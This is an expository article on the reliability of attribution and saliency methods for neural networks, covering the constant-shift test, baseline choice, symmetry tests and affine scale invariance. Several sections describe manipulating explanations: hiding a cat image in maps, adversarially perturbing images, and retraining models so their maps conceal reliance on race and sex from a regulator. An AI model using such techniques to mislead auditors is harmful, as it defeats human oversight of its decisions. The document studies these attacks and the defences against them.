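| Image | (1, 0.5) | (1.5, −3) | (1.3, 0.2) |
| Bias | 0.5 | −4 | −0.4 |
| Output | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | (2, −0.5) | (3, 3) | (2.6, −0.2) |

The target scores add up to 6, and adding the new bias of −4 gives the output of 2. A shift can therefore produce any target scores, whatever the network predicts, as long as no gradient is zero.

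### What clipping costs

Without clipping, the shifted digit is s / g, which doesn't depend on the original pixel values. Kindermans and colleagues clipped the shift to keep the digit visible, and they say the map would otherwise show only the cat.

The clipped map no longer equals s. A blank background pixel needs a shift of s / g, and it gets its target score if that shift is within the limits. Otherwise, its score has the right sign but only 0.3 times the size of the gradient. A full-ink pixel outside the cat has a target of 0, so the unclipped formula would erase its ink. The clipped shift removes only 0.3 of the ink, so the pixel keeps 70% of its original score. The map shows a cat drawn over a slightly faded digit.

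Small gradients cause much of the clipping. A background pixel with a target of 0.05 and a gradient of 0.01 would need a shift of 5, on a scale where full ink is 1. With a shift of 0.3, its score is only 0.003, so the pixel changes noticeably in the image but stays almost blank in the map. Where the gradient is zero, no shift would help, because gradient times input gives that pixel a score of 0 whatever its value. Making the cat fainter reduces the clipping, but the digit's own scores then obscure it more easily.

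### Which maps showed the cat

The cat was visible in the maps from gradient times input, integrated gradients with either the zero or the black baseline, and LRP with a zero root point. It wasn't visible in PatternAttribution's map, because that method's rule contains no pixel values.

Kindermans and colleagues derived the shift only for gradient times input, but it also worked on the other methods. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline multiplies the same shifted pixel values by an average gradient instead of g. This can alter the cat's shading but doesn't necessarily hide its outline. A black baseline subtracts the same number from every pixel, so it can't remove the cat.

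### What the manipulator has to control

The formula uses the gradient at one digit, but the same shift applies to every image. Ignoring clipping, a background pixel inside the cat gets a score of s × g′ / g for another digit with gradient g′. The score has the wrong sign wherever the two gradients have opposite signs, so the cat may break up in other digits' maps.

Whoever does this must also control the preprocessing and the first-layer biases. If they only added the cat to an image and sent it to someone else's network, the uncorrected network might change its prediction. In an ordinary convolutional network, biases alone can't absorb a cat-shaped shift, so the manipulator would also have to insert a subtraction step. This would be a strange choice of attack, since a person with that much access could simply fake the heatmap. But the experiment does establish that some of these maps can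 be made to show almost anything while the predictions stay exactly the same.

A person who sees a cat in the explanation of a handwritten digit will know something is wrong. Kindermans and colleagues point out that this safeguard may not exist for audio or text, where people can't easily judge a map by looking at it and most need attributions to understand the data. Suppose a speech classifier's preprocessing subtracts the average loudness of each frequency band. Gradient times input would then partly reflect those averages, and few listeners could tell whether the highlighted bands were wrong.

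### Changing the image instead of the encoding

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) manipulated saliency maps without changing the network. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, posted the month before the shift test, they searched for tiny changes to an image that alter the map as much as possible while keeping the predicted label.

The function max(x₁, x₂) outputs 1 at both (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), but its gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second, so all the credit moves from one pixel to the other. The gradient switches at the boundary x₁ = x₂. A ReLU network has many such boundaries between linear regions, and a small step across one can change the gradient abruptly while barely changing the output.

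Ghorbani and colleagues tested plain gradients, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients on 512 ImageNet photographs. Even when they changed each pixel randomly by 8 brightness levels, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed the same on average. That figure overstates the visible change, because random noise didn't substantially alter the maps' overall shape. Designed changes had a much larger effect, and in one example they moved the map's focus from a truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

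Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and reproduced a chosen map, as the cat experiment had. They adjusted the image step by step to reduce both the distance between its map and the target and the change in the network's output. In one case, they gave a photograph of a dog the explanation of a cat photograph. They used 100 images for each of six methods, and no classification changed. The median change in the vector of class probabilities was about 0.001.

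Of the six methods, plain gradients always pass the shift test, and PatternAttribution and LRP with the bounded-pixel rule at the pixels would pass under the right conditions. Passing the test therefore gives no protection against changes to the image. Resistance to image changes doesn't guarantee protection against shifts either. A linear network has the same gradient everywhere, so no change to the image can alter its gradient map, but a shift can still rewrite its gradient-times-input scores.

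A changed map is less clearly wrong in these experiments. As Ghorbani and colleagues stress, the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both images, and the network itself is fragile. In the max example, the output does depend on a different pixel after the change. The shift test compares two encodings of the same image, so this fragility can't explain a difference between their maps.

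### Retraining the network

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, changed the weights rather than the images. They continued training three ImageNet classifiers with an extra loss term that favored misleading maps. Their motivating example is a developer who hides an income model's reliance on race and sex from a regulator instead of removing it.

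One penalty pushed Grad-CAM's highlights to the edge of the picture, wherever the object was. Grad-CAM builds a coarse map from a late convolutional layer.

| Network | Maps fooled, of 10,000 images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 89.2% | 72.4% | 71.5% |
| ResNet50 | 97.3% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 81.8% | 74.4% | 73.7% |

Swapping the explanations of two objects was harder. When Heo and colleagues targeted LRP, they swapped the maps for "African elephant" and "firetruck" in about 95% of composite test images on VGG19, about a third on ResNet50 and none on DenseNet121.

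Retraining changes the maps even for images the manipulator has never seen, and it needs no unusual preprocessing. It can also make plain gradients misleading, which a constant shift cannot do. But it changes some predictions, so the new maps might reflect a real change in how the network decides. Heo and colleagues checked this on one network by removing pixels in order of importance. Removing them in the original map's order lowered the scores of the original and retrained networks almost equally, while using the retrained network's own map lowered the score less than a random order did. This suggests the retrained network still relied on much the same pixels as before.

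*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) explains why explanations can be manipulated so freely. Real images occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and a network's outputs on them don't determine its derivatives in directions that lead away from that part. For example, the corner pixels of MNIST images are always blank, so changing their weights alters the gradient without altering the prediction for any real digit. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), a survey, describes a manipulated network that gives false Grad-CAM maps unless the input contains a secret pattern, which restores the true maps.

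### Defences in 2025 and 2026

Many defences try to make the gradient change more slowly. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for networks with a smoothed version of the ReLU, the change in the normalized gradient between two images with equal output is at most

β × C × d

where d is the distance between the images along the surface of equal output, C depends on the weights, and β sets how sharply the smoothed ReLU bends. They compute the explanation with a small β and leave the predicting network as it is. SmoothGrad gave similar protection at a higher cost, and Heo and colleagues also found it harder to fool.

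Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, compared several remedies on a small set of ImageNet classes. Their sensitivity score is near 0 when an attack barely changes the map and can reach about 2. A ResNet50 scored 0.61 with ordinary training, 0.21 with adversarial training and 0.11 with an explicit penalty on the gradient, but the penalty made training about four times slower. A larger learning rate gave 0.10 with almost no extra computation, and accuracy rose from 77% to 83%. Replacing the ReLUs with smoothed versions after training brought the score to 0.00, but the maps then explained a network that was only 10% accurate, no better than chance. The gains often didn't carry over to maps made from a transformer's attention weights.

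*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to an image many times and certifies the pixels that reliably stay among the most important or reliably stay outside that group. Across 12 methods and five ImageNet classifiers, LRP and RISE, which covers random parts of the image, best balanced robustness with accuracy in locating the object. At the pixel level, plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients had almost no certifiable pixels. Certification does not prove that an explanation is good, since some late-layer gradient maps were highly certifiable but located objects no better than chance. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) also warns that a very stable map can point to a misleading region.

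None of these defences would remove the cat. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, which smoothing doesn't change. The certificates cover only small changes to the input of a fixed network. Anani and colleagues mostly used a radius of 0.10, measured as the Euclidean length of the whole change, whereas a shift of −1 at all 784 MNIST pixels has length 28.

Manipulating explanations is still practical. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists it as an established result for gradient-based maps, and *eXIAA* (2025) alters maps in one step without access to the network's weights or architecture. As a defence against manipulation by retraining the network, *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) proposes explaining the differences between class scores. Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a method that explains a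 single score can pick up this added amount even though it has no effect on the decision.

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) shows how cryptography can restrict what a model's owner does. In its system, a bank commits to one set of weights and explanation settings, then proves to each customer that it used them, without revealing the weights. In tests on small networks, a proof took at most 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. This prevents the bank from swapping models between the prediction and the explanation, but the bank still chooses the model and the encoding beforehand. The system uses LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs around the input. In the paper's formulation, that linear model has no constant term to absorb a shift, so a bank could prove that it had computed the scores correctly even if another encoding of the same data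 would have given different scores.

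## What have later studies found on other data and with other transformations?

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans and colleagues tested one small network trained on MNIST and compared its saliency maps by eye. Other researchers have since measured how much the reference matters for photographs, tabular data and climate maps, and some have tested saliency methods under very different transformations. Most of them retrain the network on re-encoded data or change the baseline directly instead of building a matched pair of networks, so their results isolate the effect of a constant shift less cleanly but show more of what happens in practice.

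### The blind spot moves with zero

Brocki and Chung (2020), in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, studied Rectified Gradients, a method that drops small values during the backward pass and then multiplies the result by the pixel values. They pasted a black square onto a random 2,000 of 4,000 photographs and trained a small convolutional network to detect whether an image had a square. The network classified 99.8% of the test images correctly. The photographs had nothing to do with the label, so a good map should highlight the square. Rectified Gradients gave every pixel inside the square a score of exactly zero, because black was encoded as 0. When Brocki and Chung left out the final multiplication, the square appeared in the map.

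Preprocessing can move the blind spot without removing it. Many ImageNet classifiers take pixel values between −0.5 and 0.5 instead of 0 and 255, so zero represents middle grey rather than black. On a ResNet50 with this encoding, the blind spot was at middle grey, and the maps suppressed much of the plumage of great grey owls. Brocki and Chung used different networks for the squares and the owls, so this isn't a strict shift test, but the blind spot moved as the formula for gradient times input predicts.

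### Centring the columns of a table

Subtracting each column's average from a table of data is probably the most common constant shift. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, measured its effect on simulated data, where they knew each feature's true contribution. Each outcome was the sum of contributions from 12 features plus random noise. A feature's contribution was proportional to its value in some simulations and followed a bent line or a function with jumps in others.

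They trained networks on the data in three forms:

- unprocessed
- divided by each feature's largest absolute value
- standardized, which means subtracting the feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation

They repeated each setting 200 times. For every feature, they computed the correlation between its true contributions and its attributions across 1,000 test cases.

Only standardization changes which input counts as zero. The networks predicted about equally well on all three forms of the data, but on data that Koenen and Wright had not centred, methods with a zero baseline gave less accurate and less stable attributions. The decline was larger for more complicated effects. Using each feature's average as the baseline fixed this for methods that let the user choose one, such as integrated gradients (IG) and DeepLIFT. Each form of the data had its own trained network, so some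 of the differences could come from training, but the improvement with the new baseline suggests that most came from the choice of baseline.

Correlation also understates how much the baseline matters. For a linear effect, a feature with weight w and value x gets the attribution w(x − x′), so changing the baseline x′ shifts the feature's score by the same amount in every test case and doesn't change the correlation. In one of Koenen and Wright's examples, a feature with a mean of 2 and a weight of 1 gets an average score of about 2 with a zero baseline and about 0 with its mean as the baseline. A feature can therefore move from the top of the ranking to the bottom without any loss of correlation. Koenen and Wright conclude that attribution methods disagree so often more because of their different baselines than because of differences in quality.

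Plain gradients, which always pass the shift test, did badly here at dividing up a particular prediction among the features. For a linear effect, the gradient is nearly the same in every case, so it can't show how much the feature contributed to each one. Plain gradients were good at finding which features the network uses. In another simulation, only 10 of 20 features affected the outcome, and for linear effects plain gradients picked out those 10 almost perfectly.

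### Preprocessing that does more than shift

*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found that common ways of preparing data can also significantly change the output of SHAP, a popular family of methods for estimating Shapley values. The paper describes an attack that uses such steps to hide the importance of a protected feature while barely changing the predictions. Like the cat-shaped shift, the attack works because whoever controls the encoding has some control over the explanation.

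*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested discretization, which replaces exact numbers with ranges, such as "40 to 49" for an age of 43. The model's ROC-AUC, a measure of how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones, changed by at most 0.004, but for most cases the attributions changed by more than the explainer's own noise. The paper also warns that LIME discretizes numeric features by default, so it can impose a representation that the user didn't choose.

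A discretized model receives less information than the original, so a change in its explanation may be justified. A constant shift removes no information, so a changed map in the shift test is stronger evidence of a problem than a changed explanation in these experiments. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* leaves open whether it is good or bad for an explanation to respond to the representation, since that depends on what the user takes the explanation to be about.

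*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) avoids part of the difficulty by explaining the preprocessing and the model together:

f(x) = g(T(x))

Here T is the preprocessing, g is the trained model, and x is a row of the original table. The purpose was to get one score for a feature such as occupation, instead of a separate score for each column that encodes it. The arrangement also keeps constant shifts from changing the attributions. If T subtracts a different number and the first-layer biases of g compensate, f is still the same function of the original table, so SHAP gives the same attributions as long as the background data are in the original units and the random draws are the same.

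### Six baselines on five tables

In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) compared six kinds of baseline using IG, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP. They used five real datasets of 1,993 to 50,000 rows, covering movement sensors, card fraud, crime rates, spam and COMPAS, a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. To test the attributions, they replaced the features with the highest attributions with random noise and measured how far the model's F1 score fell. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the model flags. A steep fall suggests that the attributions found features the model needed.

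No baseline was best everywhere. A constant, a blurred row, the original row plus Gaussian noise and an average over training data all did well. Uniform noise and the maximum-distance baseline often did no better than removing features at random. Sturmfels and colleagues had found uniform noise competitive on photographs, so a ranking of baselines on images doesn't necessarily hold for tabular data. Haug and colleagues suggest that uniform noise produces rows unlike any in the data, and that attributions improve as the baseline gets closer to the data's distribution.

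The good result for a constant baseline may depend on preprocessing. Haug and colleagues first standardized the continuous features, so a baseline of zero was the average row, much like the baseline they computed from training data. Without standardization, zero would have meant an age of 0 or an email of length 0.

A zero baseline does not represent missing information when categories are coded as integers. Haug and colleagues, who coded non-numeric categories this way, point out that for a feature with the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, zero is one of the categories. Numbering them from 1 to 4 instead would shift that column by a constant, and a zero baseline would then match no category. Koenen and Wright also found that zero-baseline methods lost quality with integer-coded categories.

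### One climate map and four baselines

*Carefully Choose the Baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2023), a climate science study, kept the network and input fixed and varied only the baseline. The data came from 80 runs of a climate model covering 1850 to 2100. The network takes a map of one year's surface temperatures, with 10,512 grid cells, and estimates the global average temperature that remains after removing natural fluctuations such as El Niño. Its average error was about 0.07 °C on the 10 runs held back for testing.

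For one simulated map of 2022, the network's estimate was 15.4 °C. IG and Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, gave almost identical attribution maps for this estimate whenever they used the same baseline, but the maps for different baselines looked quite different.

| Baseline | Network's output at the baseline | Sum of the attributions | Regions that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | About 0 °C | About 15.4 °C | Most of the zone between 55°S and 55°N |
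| Average of 1850–80 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Most of the globe, especially the Himalayas and eastern Asia |

The Himalayas matter a great deal for distinguishing 2022 from the nineteenth century, but not for distinguishing it from a planet at 0 °C. A network with 12 hidden layers instead of 2 gave very similar results. Mamalakis and colleagues regard this dependence on the baseline as useful, because scientists can use different baselines to answer different questions. They object to leaving the choice of baseline unstated, which they say is typical in their field. They also warn against comparing two methods that use different baselines, since the effect of the baselines could be mistaken for a difference between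 the methods.

Converting the maps from degrees Celsius to kelvins adds 273.15 to every grid cell without changing the temperatures they represent. With corrected biases, the network would still estimate 15.4 °C. The three baselines made from climate data would be converted along with the input, so their attributions would stay the same. But a baseline of zero would now represent a planet at absolute zero, and the attributions would have to account for the difference between 15.4 °C and the network's output for such a planet.

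*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defends zero as a reasonable, if arbitrary, baseline because a network's output for an all-zero input is often close to zero. That was true of the climate network in degrees Celsius, but there is no reason to expect it in kelvins.

### Common quality metrics have the same weakness

Researchers often choose between saliency methods with a metric called Deletion. It replaces pixels one by one, from highest attribution to lowest, and adds up the class scores along the way. A low total means the score fell quickly, so methods with lower totals rank higher. The replacement values are the metric's own baseline.

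*Back to the Baseline* compared 11 baselines for the Deletion metric, including black, average colour, noise and shuffled pixels. On a ResNet50 and more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the metric's ranking of over 15 attribution methods depended heavily on the choice of baseline. The rankings for a vision transformer were just as unstable.

A linear network shows why. Replacing pixel i with the value rᵢ lowers the output by

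wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ)

This is also the pixel's attribution under IG with baseline r. In a linear network, IG therefore gets the best possible Deletion total when it uses the same baseline as the metric. *Back to the Baseline* proves this for a baseline of zero, where gradient times input and two methods that cover parts of the image are also optimal.

The paper also concludes that plain gradients are optimal if the metric adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel. The ranking then doesn't depend on the pixel values, but the proof has the order backwards. The noise averages 0.5, so it raises the output wherever the weight is positive, and starting with the lowest-weight pixel gives the lowest total. The broader conclusion still holds, because different rankings are optimal for the two baselines.

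Deletion with a zero baseline can't detect the failure that the shift test exposes. In the two-pixel network from the earlier sections, the totals for the two possible orders are:

| Order of replacement | Original network f1 | Shifted network f2 |
|---|---|---|
| First pixel, then second | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 |
| Second pixel, then first | 2.5 + 0.5 = 3 | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 |

Replacing the first pixel first gives the better total before the shift, but replacing the second pixel first does after it. Gradient times input ranks the pixels in these orders, so it gets the better total both times, even though its two rankings contradict each other. Plain gradients rank the first pixel highest in both encodings, so they get the worse total after the shift. If the experimenter also moves the metric's baseline to −1, the totals for f2 return to 0.5 and 3.

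It is easy to use the same reference for the attribution baseline and the perturbation test. *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* (2026), for example, gives IG a baseline of zero in normalized pixel values, which is the average colour, and also replaces pixels with the average colour in its perturbation test. But the paper states both choices, so readers can account for the overlap.

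The alternatives to Deletion also have problems. Insertion starts from a fully replaced image and restores the most important pixels first. Its rankings were more stable on the ResNet50, but about 80% of its score came from images unlike the network's training data. A third metric, the Insertion score minus the Deletion score, still depended on the baseline.

*Back to the Baseline* proposes generating, for each network, a baseline image that brings the inputs to the last layer as close to zero as possible. If an image does this for f1, the same image plus m does it for f2, so this kind of baseline can adjust to a constant shift.

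### Moving, reordering and rotating the input

A constant shift is one of many changes that can leave a prediction unchanged. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) tests what happens when a network's parameters are rewritten without changing the function it computes, and calls the shift test an "input-side analogue" of this. Such a rewrite can change the gradients with respect to the parameters but not those with respect to the pixels.

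Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, cite the shift test and extend its idea to symmetries. A symmetry here is a reversible transformation that leaves a model's prediction unchanged, such as starting a heartbeat recording at a different point in its cycle. A symmetry group is a set of symmetries that includes every combination of its members and the inverse of each.

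They distinguish two ways in which an explanation e(x) can respond properly when a symmetry g turns the input x into gx:

- It is invariant if e(gx) = e(x). This is the right behaviour for an explanation that lists the most influential training examples, since the list shouldn't depend on where the recording starts.
- It is equivariant if e(gx) = g e(x). This is the right behaviour for a saliency map, which should move with the heartbeat.

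To score each property, the experimenter applies every symmetry in the group, or a random sample if there are too many, and compares each resulting explanation with the one the definition requires. The score is the average cosine similarity between the two. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers are positive multiples of each other and 0 when they are orthogonal, so a perfect score is 1 and multiplying a whole map by a positive number doesn't change the score.

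Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that saliency maps from IG and similar methods are equivariant under a symmetry if it leaves the baseline unchanged and only permutes the features, which means it moves values between positions without altering them. The same is true of methods that replace one feature at a time with its baseline value.

The model f(x) = x₁ + x₂ illustrates the condition on the baseline, because swapping its two inputs doesn't change the output. With a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives (2, 1) for the input (2, 1) and (1, 2) for the swapped input, as it should. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives (1, 1) for the original input and (0, 2) for the swapped one, when it should give (1, 1) for both. The cosine similarity between (1, 1) and (0, 2) is 0.71. The equivariance score averages this with the similarity of 1 for not swapping, so it is about 0.85.

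The transformation has to be a permutation because IG multiplies each feature's gradient by its distance from the baseline. Reordering the features reorders both lists, so the products stay the same but appear in the new order. This isn't true of transformations that alter the values. For f(x) = x², changing the sign of x doesn't change the output, and IG with a zero baseline gives x² for both inputs. Strict equivariance would require −x² for the second input. That requirement seems less reasonable than IG's result, since the feature raised the output by the same amount in both cases.

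### What the symmetry experiments found

Crabbé and van der Schaar used seven datasets, with a type of network suited to each.

| Dataset | What the network classifies | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiograms | Heartbeats | Moving the signal in time |
| Mutagenicity | Molecules | Renumbering the atoms |
| ModelNet40 | 3D objects as sets of points | Reordering the points |
| IMDb | Film reviews | Reordering the words |
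| FashionMNIST | Pictures of clothing | Moving the picture |
| CIFAR100 and STL10 | Photographs | Rotating and reflecting |

The networks for the first five datasets are exactly invariant, so any equivariance score below 1 indicates a problem with the explanation. IG with a zero baseline meets both conditions on these datasets. Gradient Shap, a version of expected gradients, and Feature Permutation, which replaces a feature's value with one from another example, consistently scored below 1. In some of the worst FashionMNIST cases, moving the Gradient Shap map along with the picture gave a map whose similarity to the one computed for the moved picture was between 0.06 and 0.21, although the prediction barely changed.

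Crabbé and van der Schaar blame the random baselines of these two methods. Randomness alone may explain part of the problem, because two runs on the same picture can also differ. Their first guideline is to use a baseline that every symmetry in the group leaves unchanged.

The photograph classifiers are only approximately invariant, and their saliency maps were much less reliable. During training, the predictions stayed almost unchanged under rotation and reflection while the gradients lost their equivariance. When Crabbé and van der Schaar applied the STL10 networks to a related set of photographs, the average scores were 0.87 for IG, 0.85 for DeepLIFT and 0.81 for Gradient Shap. Two functions can have nearly equal values and quite different slopes, so nearly matching predictions do not guarantee nearly matching gradients in a shift test on a convolutional network with uncorrected padding.

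Sensitivity is a common measure of how much a saliency map changes when the input changes slightly. On the heartbeat data, its correlation with equivariance ranged from −0.23 to −0.62, depending on the method. More sensitive maps tended to be less equivariant, but the relationship was too weak for one test to replace the other.

### Why zero works for symmetries and fails for shifts

Crabbé and van der Schaar used a zero baseline wherever a method needed one. This met their condition that the transformation leave the baseline unchanged, because moving, reordering or rotating an all-zero input gives the same input back. A nonzero constant shift m changes every baseline, since no fixed image x′ satisfies x′ + m = x′. Their guideline therefore can't apply to constant shifts as written.

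A symmetry test compares saliency maps for two inputs to one network, while the shift test usually compares maps from two networks with different biases. If the picture moves, the saliency map should move with it, but the map should stay the same when only the encoding changes.

Both tests require the baseline to transform as the data do. With a fixed baseline and a single network, the symmetry must leave the baseline unchanged, which is Crabbé and van der Schaar's condition. Under a constant shift m, the baseline must shift by m too. The general requirement also allows baselines that Crabbé and van der Schaar's guideline excludes, such as a blurred copy of the input picture. The copy moves with the picture, so IG is still equivariant.

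A baseline can therefore pass one test and fail the other, as these results for IG show:

| Baseline | One picture moves sideways | Every pixel in the dataset changes by −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Passes | Fails |
| Lowest value in the dataset, at every pixel | Passes | Passes |
| Average image of the dataset | Fails, unless the average is a uniform colour | Passes |
| Blurred copy of the picture | Passes if the blur wraps around at the edges | Passes without zero padding |
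| All the training images, averaging the results | Passes only if the set contains every moved copy equally often | Passes |

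## Is failing the test a fault of the method, or of a reference left behind?

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans and colleagues treat a changed map as evidence against the method that produced it. They make input invariance a prerequisite for reliable attribution, so they give integrated gradients (IG) only partial credit, because it passes the test with some baselines but not others.

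The case for IG is that it divides the difference between two outputs, one for the image and one for the baseline, among the pixels. In the two-pixel network from the earlier sections, the shift leaves the prediction at 2 but raises the output at a zero baseline. This makes the difference smaller, so the scores, which add up to that difference, can't all stay the same.

The disagreement comes partly from the two versions of completeness. Kindermans and colleagues expect the scores to add up to the output, which the shift doesn't change, so it seems reasonable to expect that the scores won't change either. Under IG's version, the scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline, which changes if the input is shifted but the baseline isn't.

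On this view, the fault lies in the reference, because the baseline stays at zero when the inputs are shifted. Similarly, subtracting yesterday's temperature in Celsius from today's in Fahrenheit gives a wrong answer because the two temperatures are on different scales.

### Converting the reference with the data

The formal version of this argument is an axiom called affine scale invariance, which comes from economics. Cost-sharing theory studies how to divide a joint cost among people according to what each demands. In 1999, Friedman and Moulin used an axiom called scale invariance, which requires that no one's share depend on the units used to measure demands.

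Cost sharing has a natural reference, so units were the main concern. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) explains that cost sharing compares everyone's demands with zero demand, which costs nothing.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) extended the theory to changes between any two sets of values. In one example, a firm wants to know why its spending on foreign supplies rose since last quarter. The firm may have bought more, the supplier may have raised its price, or the exchange rate may have moved. The reference is last quarter's figures. These are ordinary data, so anyone converting one quarter's figures to new units would convert the other's too.

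Some variables have no natural zero either, so Sun and Sundararajan adopted a stronger axiom that also covers the zero point. They credit it to a 1996 working paper by Sprumont and Wang. Sundararajan later co-invented IG. Kindermans and colleagues thank him for feedback on their paper but don't mention the axiom.

Suppose someone re-encodes feature i by multiplying it by a nonzero number c and adding d. The new model g undoes the conversion and then applies the old model f:

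g(…, uᵢ, …) = f(…, (uᵢ − d)/c, …)

The axiom requires every attribution to stay the same when the input and the baseline both go through the conversion. Sundararajan and Najmi give the same axiom for machine-learning models, although their formula has the two functions the wrong way round.

Both papers use temperature as an example. Suppose a model's output rises by 2 for every degree Celsius, today is 25 °C, and yesterday was 10 °C. Converting to Fahrenheit multiplies the temperature by 1.8 and adds 32, so the model's weight has to shrink from 2 to 2/1.8, about 1.11.

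| | Celsius | Fahrenheit |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 25 | 77 |
| Weight | 2 | 1.11 |
| Baseline: yesterday | 10 | 50 |
| Attribution relative to yesterday | 30 | 30 |
| Baseline: zero | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution relative to zero | 50 | 85.6 |

Using Celsius or Fahrenheit makes no difference when the baseline is yesterday's temperature. It matters when the baseline is zero, because 0 °F is about −17.8 °C. Today's temperature is therefore further above 0 °F than above 0 °C, and gets more credit in Fahrenheit.

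### Why integrated gradients satisfies the axiom

The proof covers any number of features at once, each with its own cᵢ and dᵢ. Write u = c ⊙ x + d for the converted input and u′ = c ⊙ x′ + d for the converted baseline. The conversion has three effects on the calculation:

1. The distance that each feature travels grows by its scale factor, because uᵢ − u′ᵢ = cᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). The dᵢ cancels.
2. Every point on the new line is the converted version of a point on the old one, because u′ + α(u − u′) = c ⊙ (x′ + α(x − x′)) + d.
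3. At each of these points the derivative shrinks by the same factor, because ∂g/∂uᵢ = (1/cᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Putting these together gives

IGᵢ(g, u; u′) = cᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (1/cᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ dα = IGᵢ(f, x; x′)

The shift test uses the case of this axiom where every cᵢ is 1 and d is the shift m, so the converted model g is the shifted network f2. An experimenter who keeps the baseline x′ at zero converts the image and the model but not the baseline, which is the only departure from the axiom.

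Sun and Sundararajan prove the result for a wider class of methods. Each method takes a fixed path, or a mixture of paths, between opposite corners of a cube and stretches it to fit between the baseline and the input. IG uses the straight diagonal. Baseline Shapley averages over all the paths that follow the cube's edges, changing one feature at a time.

The axiom covers conversions of each feature separately, but some changes of encoding combine features. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, consider a credit model that uses a borrower's late payments and income. One lender might keep separate counts of payments less than three months late and payments more than three months late. Another might record the total number of late payments and the number more than three months late. Both records contain the same information.

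In their example, the borrower has only the longer kind of late payment, and the predicted probability of default rises from almost 0 at the baseline to almost 1. IG attributes 0.8 of this increase to late payments as a group under either record. Baseline Shapley attributes about 1/2 to them under the first record and 2/3 under the second, where two late-payment features, instead of one, are each enough to trigger the prediction. A method can therefore satisfy affine scale invariance and still depend on how someone chose to record the data.

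### A house in Taipei

Butler, Feng and Djurić (2024), in *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes*, checked the axiom on real data. They trained a Gaussian process, a model that predicts a value along with its uncertainty, to predict house values in New Taipei City from six features. They had normalized the features, as is usual, and wanted to know whether this had distorted the explanations.

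The baseline was the average house, and the prediction being explained was the value of a house left out of the training data. The house's features looked quite different before and after normalization, but the Integrated Gradients attributions were identical. For example, the house was further than average from a subway station, which lowered its predicted value by the same amount with or without normalization.

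The proof guarantees this result, so one house is enough to illustrate it. But the two sets of attributions would have differed if the baseline had been zero in both the normalized and the raw data. Zero in the normalized data is the average house, while zero in the raw data is a house with every feature at zero, including its distance from the station.

The guarantee also applies only to one model in two encodings. Butler and colleagues point out that normalization can affect training, so a model retrained on normalized data may give different attributions because it is a different model.

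Their analysis also suggests that leaving the baseline unchanged when the inputs shift can make attributions more uncertain. In a linear model with uncertain weights, the standard deviation of an attribution is the weight's standard deviation times the feature's distance from the baseline. Suppose the temperature model's weight is 2 ± 0.1. Relative to yesterday, today's attribution is 30 ± 1.5. If the modeller switches to kelvins but leaves the baseline at zero, the attribution becomes about 596 ± 30, so its uncertainty is as large as the effect of the change since yesterday.

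### A published criticism of the test

Tan (2022) argues in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* that Kindermans and colleagues' comparison of baselines "lacks fairness", because the black baseline adapts to the shifted data while the zero baseline stays where it was. When Tan repeated the experiment with a uniform shift of 0.5 and moved the zero baseline by 0.5 as well, the explanation stayed the same.

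Another of Tan's experiments suggests that the best baseline changes when the data is shifted. Tan tried every uniform grey level as a baseline for 100 MNIST digits and compared the resulting maps with a combined map from several explanation methods. The best grey levels were around zero for the original network but tended to move away from zero for a shifted copy of it. Keeping the zero baseline after the shift would therefore have produced maps that agreed less well with the combined map, although the combined map is only a stand-in for the truth.

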